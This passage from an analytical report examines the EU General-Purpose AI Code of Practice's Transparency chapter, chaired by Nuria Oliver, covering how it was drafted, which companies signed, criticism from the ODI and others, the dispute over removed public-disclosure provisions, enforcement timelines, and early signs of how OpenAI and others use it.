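On the other hand, providers now had a deadline for answering downstream requests, whereas before they only had to act "in a timely manner". Several questions that had covered only training data now covered testing and validation data too. The recommended length for describing the training process doubled from 200 to 400 words. Measure 1.2 now referred to information "necessary" for the authorities' tasks instead of "strictly necessary", although the stricter phrase remains in the chapter's commitment and on the Form. Lobbying by model providers can hardly explain these changes. The deadline in particular is closer to what Benifei and others wanted for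 downstream companies.

### Which companies signed

Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July 2025. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Kaplan's statement that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". These objections did not single out the Transparency chapter, but Meta could have signed that chapter alone. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) points out that the Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters. Meta therefore either objected to the documentation rules too or saw too little benefit in signing them separately.

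Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". OpenAI and Mistral, which had also wanted a delay, had already said they would sign.

A day after Google's announcement, xAI agreed to sign only the Safety and Security chapter, the clearest case of a company signing part of the Code and leaving out the documentation rules. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said that parts of the Act and the Code unrelated to safety were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". That criticism seems to include transparency, though xAI didn't name any item on the Form. Like Meta, it could have signed Oliver's chapter without the copyright one.

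The US government remained hostile. It accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign when the first signatures were published on 1 August, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

The European Commission now lists 21 signatories of the full Code, with xAI listed separately. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER and AI Studio Delta. An earlier version of the page had 28 names besides xAI. Eight of them, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, no longer appear, and AI Studio Delta is new. None of the eight is a major model developer, and the page gives no reason why they left the list.

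Apple and Hugging Face were reportedly invited to the provider workshops, but neither has signed the code. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed it either.

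## What has Oliver said about the Code, and how has the chapter been received and used?

Oliver seems to have published almost nothing about the Code under her name alone. Her known statements, which she signed with other chairs, present the Transparency chapter mainly as a convenient way for companies to comply with the law. The chapter's critics are more concerned that the public will see very little of what companies document.

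### Statements Oliver signed with others

Two short introductory notes, one in the third draft and one in the final chapter, probably come closest to Oliver's own view, because only she and Bommasani signed them. In both, Oliver and Bommasani call the Model Documentation Form "user-friendly" and explain that a company can use it to put everything the law requires in one place. They add that the Form shows who should receive each item, but they don't mention the public in either note. They also say that authorities may ask only for what they strictly need and that recipients must keep the information confidential.

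The notes differ on one point that matters to customers. According to the note in the third draft, companies should give downstream providers their information "proactively". The final note omits this, although the instruction is still on the Form.

Oliver and the other 12 chairs and vice-chairs signed the opening statements of the second and third drafts, which concern the whole Code. In the second draft they admitted that they had spent their time refining individual measures rather than making the parts "seamlessly fit together". In the third, they wrote that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". They also set out the drafting principles that measures should be specific, hard to circumvent and no more burdensome than their purpose justifies, and that small companies should have simpler ways to comply. Because the statements were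 joint, any given sentence may have come from a chair who worked on copyright or systemic risk rather than from Oliver.

### Statements under Oliver's own name

On 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft, three members of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee visited ELLIS Alicante. According to an ELLIS Alicante press release (2025), Oliver opened the meeting with a presentation on the foundation and the wider ELLIS network, and the discussion then turned to AI safety and the Code. The press release doesn't quote her on the Code.

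In a November 2025 article on AI for social good in the Spanish magazine *Telos*, Oliver (2025) argued that society needs AI to deal with problems such as climate change and an ageing population. Her CV, Fundación Banco Sabadell's *Currículum Nuria Oliver* (2025), lists her role as chair of the transparency group. No interview, article or talk in which Oliver alone discusses the final Code has been found.

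The confidentiality declaration the chairs signed may explain part of this silence. But it covers the details of the drafting, so it would not obviously stop a chair from defending the published text. Some of her colleagues have been more visible. One vice-chair, Zacherl, put the final text on an unofficial website (*Code of Practice*, 2025), along with answers chairs had written to common questions. Bommasani continued to work on an annual index of how transparent AI developers are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover how companies acquire data. Oliver is not an author of the index, so it can't be taken as her view.

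### How much the public learns

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that promotes the responsible use of data, gave the drafters three rounds of feedback on transparency. It called the final Code "an important step forward" but wants future versions to require companies to publish their documentation. It argues mainly that researchers, journalists and civil society groups need this information to understand a model's social, ethical and environmental effects.

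The institute also criticised the Form's open text boxes, which ask for things like a "general description" of the training data. A company could fill these in with a few vague sentences. The ODI warned of "transparency washing", in which an organisation appears open without becoming more accountable. This objection is serious by the chairs' own standard, since they had wanted specific measures that were hard to circumvent. The Form recommends a length for most descriptions but often gives little guidance on what a good answer contains.

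To fix this, the institute proposed fixed criteria for each description, with separate guidance for small organisations, and a machine-readable format that would let regulators compare models. The final version made comparison harder by letting companies keep the information in any format they like. The AI Office could therefore receive the same items in a different layout from every company, so the single form is convenient mainly for the companies.

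The ODI asked for the names of the organisations that curate and annotate data, and for details of the people who do this work. The second draft would have given authorities much of this information, but the chairs removed that provision from the third. The institute welcomed that the final version requires more detail on how companies obtain and select their data. It also proposed that outside researchers assess a model's likely effects before release and publish their findings. That proposal goes well beyond documentation and would be hard to base on Article 53.

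Confidentiality, the last point in Oliver and Bommasani's note, justifies some of the secrecy, because a detailed account of how a company trained its model could help its competitors. But it is a much weaker reason to withhold the items meant for downstream providers, such as the licence type or a broad range for the number of parameters, because any company that intends to build on the model can get them.

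The chapter only encourages companies to consider disclosure. It could have encouraged them to publish at least those items. The copyright half of Working Group 1 went a little further in the third draft, encouraging signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy.

Other groups were more positive. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits, found that the final Code included most of its recommendations. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, complained in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the drafters had put private interests first, but welcomed "detailed, publicly accessible documentation" of models' architecture and design choices. WITNESS misread the chapter, which does not require companies to publish that documentation.

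### The dispute over last-minute removals

On 3 July 2025, a week before publication, participants in an online plenary saw a presentation of the main changes in the final version. The next day, six organisations and four individuals wrote to the Commission and all the chairs to protest against the "deletion of public transparency provisions". Their letter, which appears in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025), asked them to restore the wording of the second or third draft. The organisations included the writers' council, SaferAI and The Future Society.

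The letter concerns safety frameworks and model reports, in which the providers of the most capable models describe how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Those documents belong to the Safety and Security chapter, which other chairs wrote, rather than to Oliver's Transparency chapter. In the third draft, that part of the Code had a commitment called "Public transparency", under which signatories would publish information relevant to the public's understanding of systemic risks where this was necessary to assess or mitigate them.

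The final Code kept part of the idea. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, signatories still commit to publishing summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports "as necessary". The chairs may have restored part of the commitment after the letter, or the presentation may have overstated the cut. In Oliver's chapter, the sentence that encourages companies to consider public disclosure is identical in the third draft and the final version.

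A group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had raised concerns about training data in February, and the German member Axel Voss, made a similar complaint after publication. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they alleged the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute and provisions on risk to be weakened.

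They also objected that the Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, while most providers had "reportedly received the full text". If that report was right, those providers saw Oliver's chapter early too, so this objection, unlike the one about removals, concerns her work. They directed both objections at the Commission and did not name Oliver.

### Does the Act require publication?

According to the joint letter, the reason given for the deletion at the 3 July presentation was that public transparency had "no legal basis" in the Act. The letter is addressed to both the Commission and the chairs, so it is unclear which of them gave this reason. It concerned the safety documents, but it applies even more strongly to Oliver's chapter. Article 53(1)(a) and (b) name only authorities and downstream providers as recipients of the required documentation. The only document that Article 53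 requires companies to publish is a summary of their training content, under Article 53(1)(d), so the legislators evidently knew how to require publication when they wanted it.

The letter's signatories based their legal case for publishing the safety documents on the Act's aim of promoting trustworthy AI, its definition of AI literacy, and the right to information in Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. These are broad principles, and it's hard to derive a specific duty to publish from them. They also cited Article 95 of the Act, but that article concerns codes of conduct for AI systems, which are separate from codes of practice for general-purpose models.

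Their practical argument was better. Companies already have to write the documents for the AI Office, so publishing them would take little extra work, and a company could at least release them on request. This argument also applies to the Form, but it leaves out the commercial cost of letting competitors read the documents, which could be considerable for details of the training process and the exact amount of computation.

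Oliver and Bommasani could have recommended publication more firmly, even though there was no duty to publish. Under Article 56, codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which leaves room for more, and signing the Code is voluntary. Making publication a condition of compliance would have been harder to defend, especially when companies were already complaining that the Code went beyond the Act.

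### Adequacy and enforcement

The Commission and the AI Board accepted the chapter as written and found the whole Code to be an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance. They assessed the text just before the duties began to apply, so they could not consider how well companies would document their models in practice.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the AI Office could start enforcing the rules for new models one year after the rules took effect, and for existing models after two years. During the first year, a company that kept poor records for a new model was breaking the law but did not risk a fine.

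Since 2 August 2026, a company with a worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion has faced a possible fine of up to €600 million under Article 101, which caps fines at 3% of turnover. Enforcement for older models begins in August 2027. Companies will probably have replaced many of them by then, so the chapter may never matter much for those models.

### Evidence of use

OpenAI provides some of the clearest public evidence of how a signatory uses the chapter. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) listed model documentation and system cards among the resources the company offers customers. System cards are reports on a model's testing and safety, which OpenAI had been publishing for years before the Code. The post does not mention the Model Documentation Form, and its section on transparency covers the labelling of AI-generated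 content, which falls under a different code.

According to OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act*, customers can request "relevant EU AI Act model documentation" through an online contact form. OpenAI uses the same form for complaints about its compliance with the Code's Copyright chapter. It publishes its training-content summaries, as the Act requires.

OpenAI has therefore set up the kind of contact point that Measure 1.2 requires. But customers apparently have to ask for the documentation, whereas under the Model Documentation Form companies are supposed to provide the downstream items proactively. This is partly due to the chapter's own wording, since Measure 1.2 requires companies to publish contact details so that downstream providers can "request access". OpenAI promises to acknowledge and review messages but doesn't mention the chapter's 14-day limit. Only those who receive the documentation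 can judge how complete or useful it is.

The ODI reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and hasn't signed the Code, was among the organisations that published transparency reports "in the EU's format" soon after the Code appeared. It is unclear whether these reports used Oliver's Form or the AI Office's template for the training-content summary. If they used the Form, they would be examples of the public disclosure that the chapter encourages but does not require.

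Even less is known about how regulators use the documentation. In September 2026 the European Commission's main page on the Code did not mention any requests from the AI Office. This is only weak evidence that there had been none, because the office's enforcement powers were just a few weeks old and it may not announce its requests.

The same page describes a Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs, to help companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be well placed to settle ambiguities in the Form, such as how to round the computation figure for national authorities. It also gives signatories another regular channel to the AI Office, after complaints that they had too much access during the drafting.

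### Prospects for a revision

The Commission's page still offered the version of 10 July 2025, with no sign of an amended Transparency chapter. The ODI and WITNESS hope for changes in later versions. WITNESS also supports updating the three chapters separately, which would let the Commission revise the documentation rules without reopening the arguments over copyright and systemic risk.

A stricter chapter would still need companies to accept it. In the third draft, Oliver and colleagues wrote that the AI Office could encourage updates to the Code, but that signatories would have to sign them. If the same applies to the final Code, a company could reject a new duty to publish its documentation by declining to sign the update.
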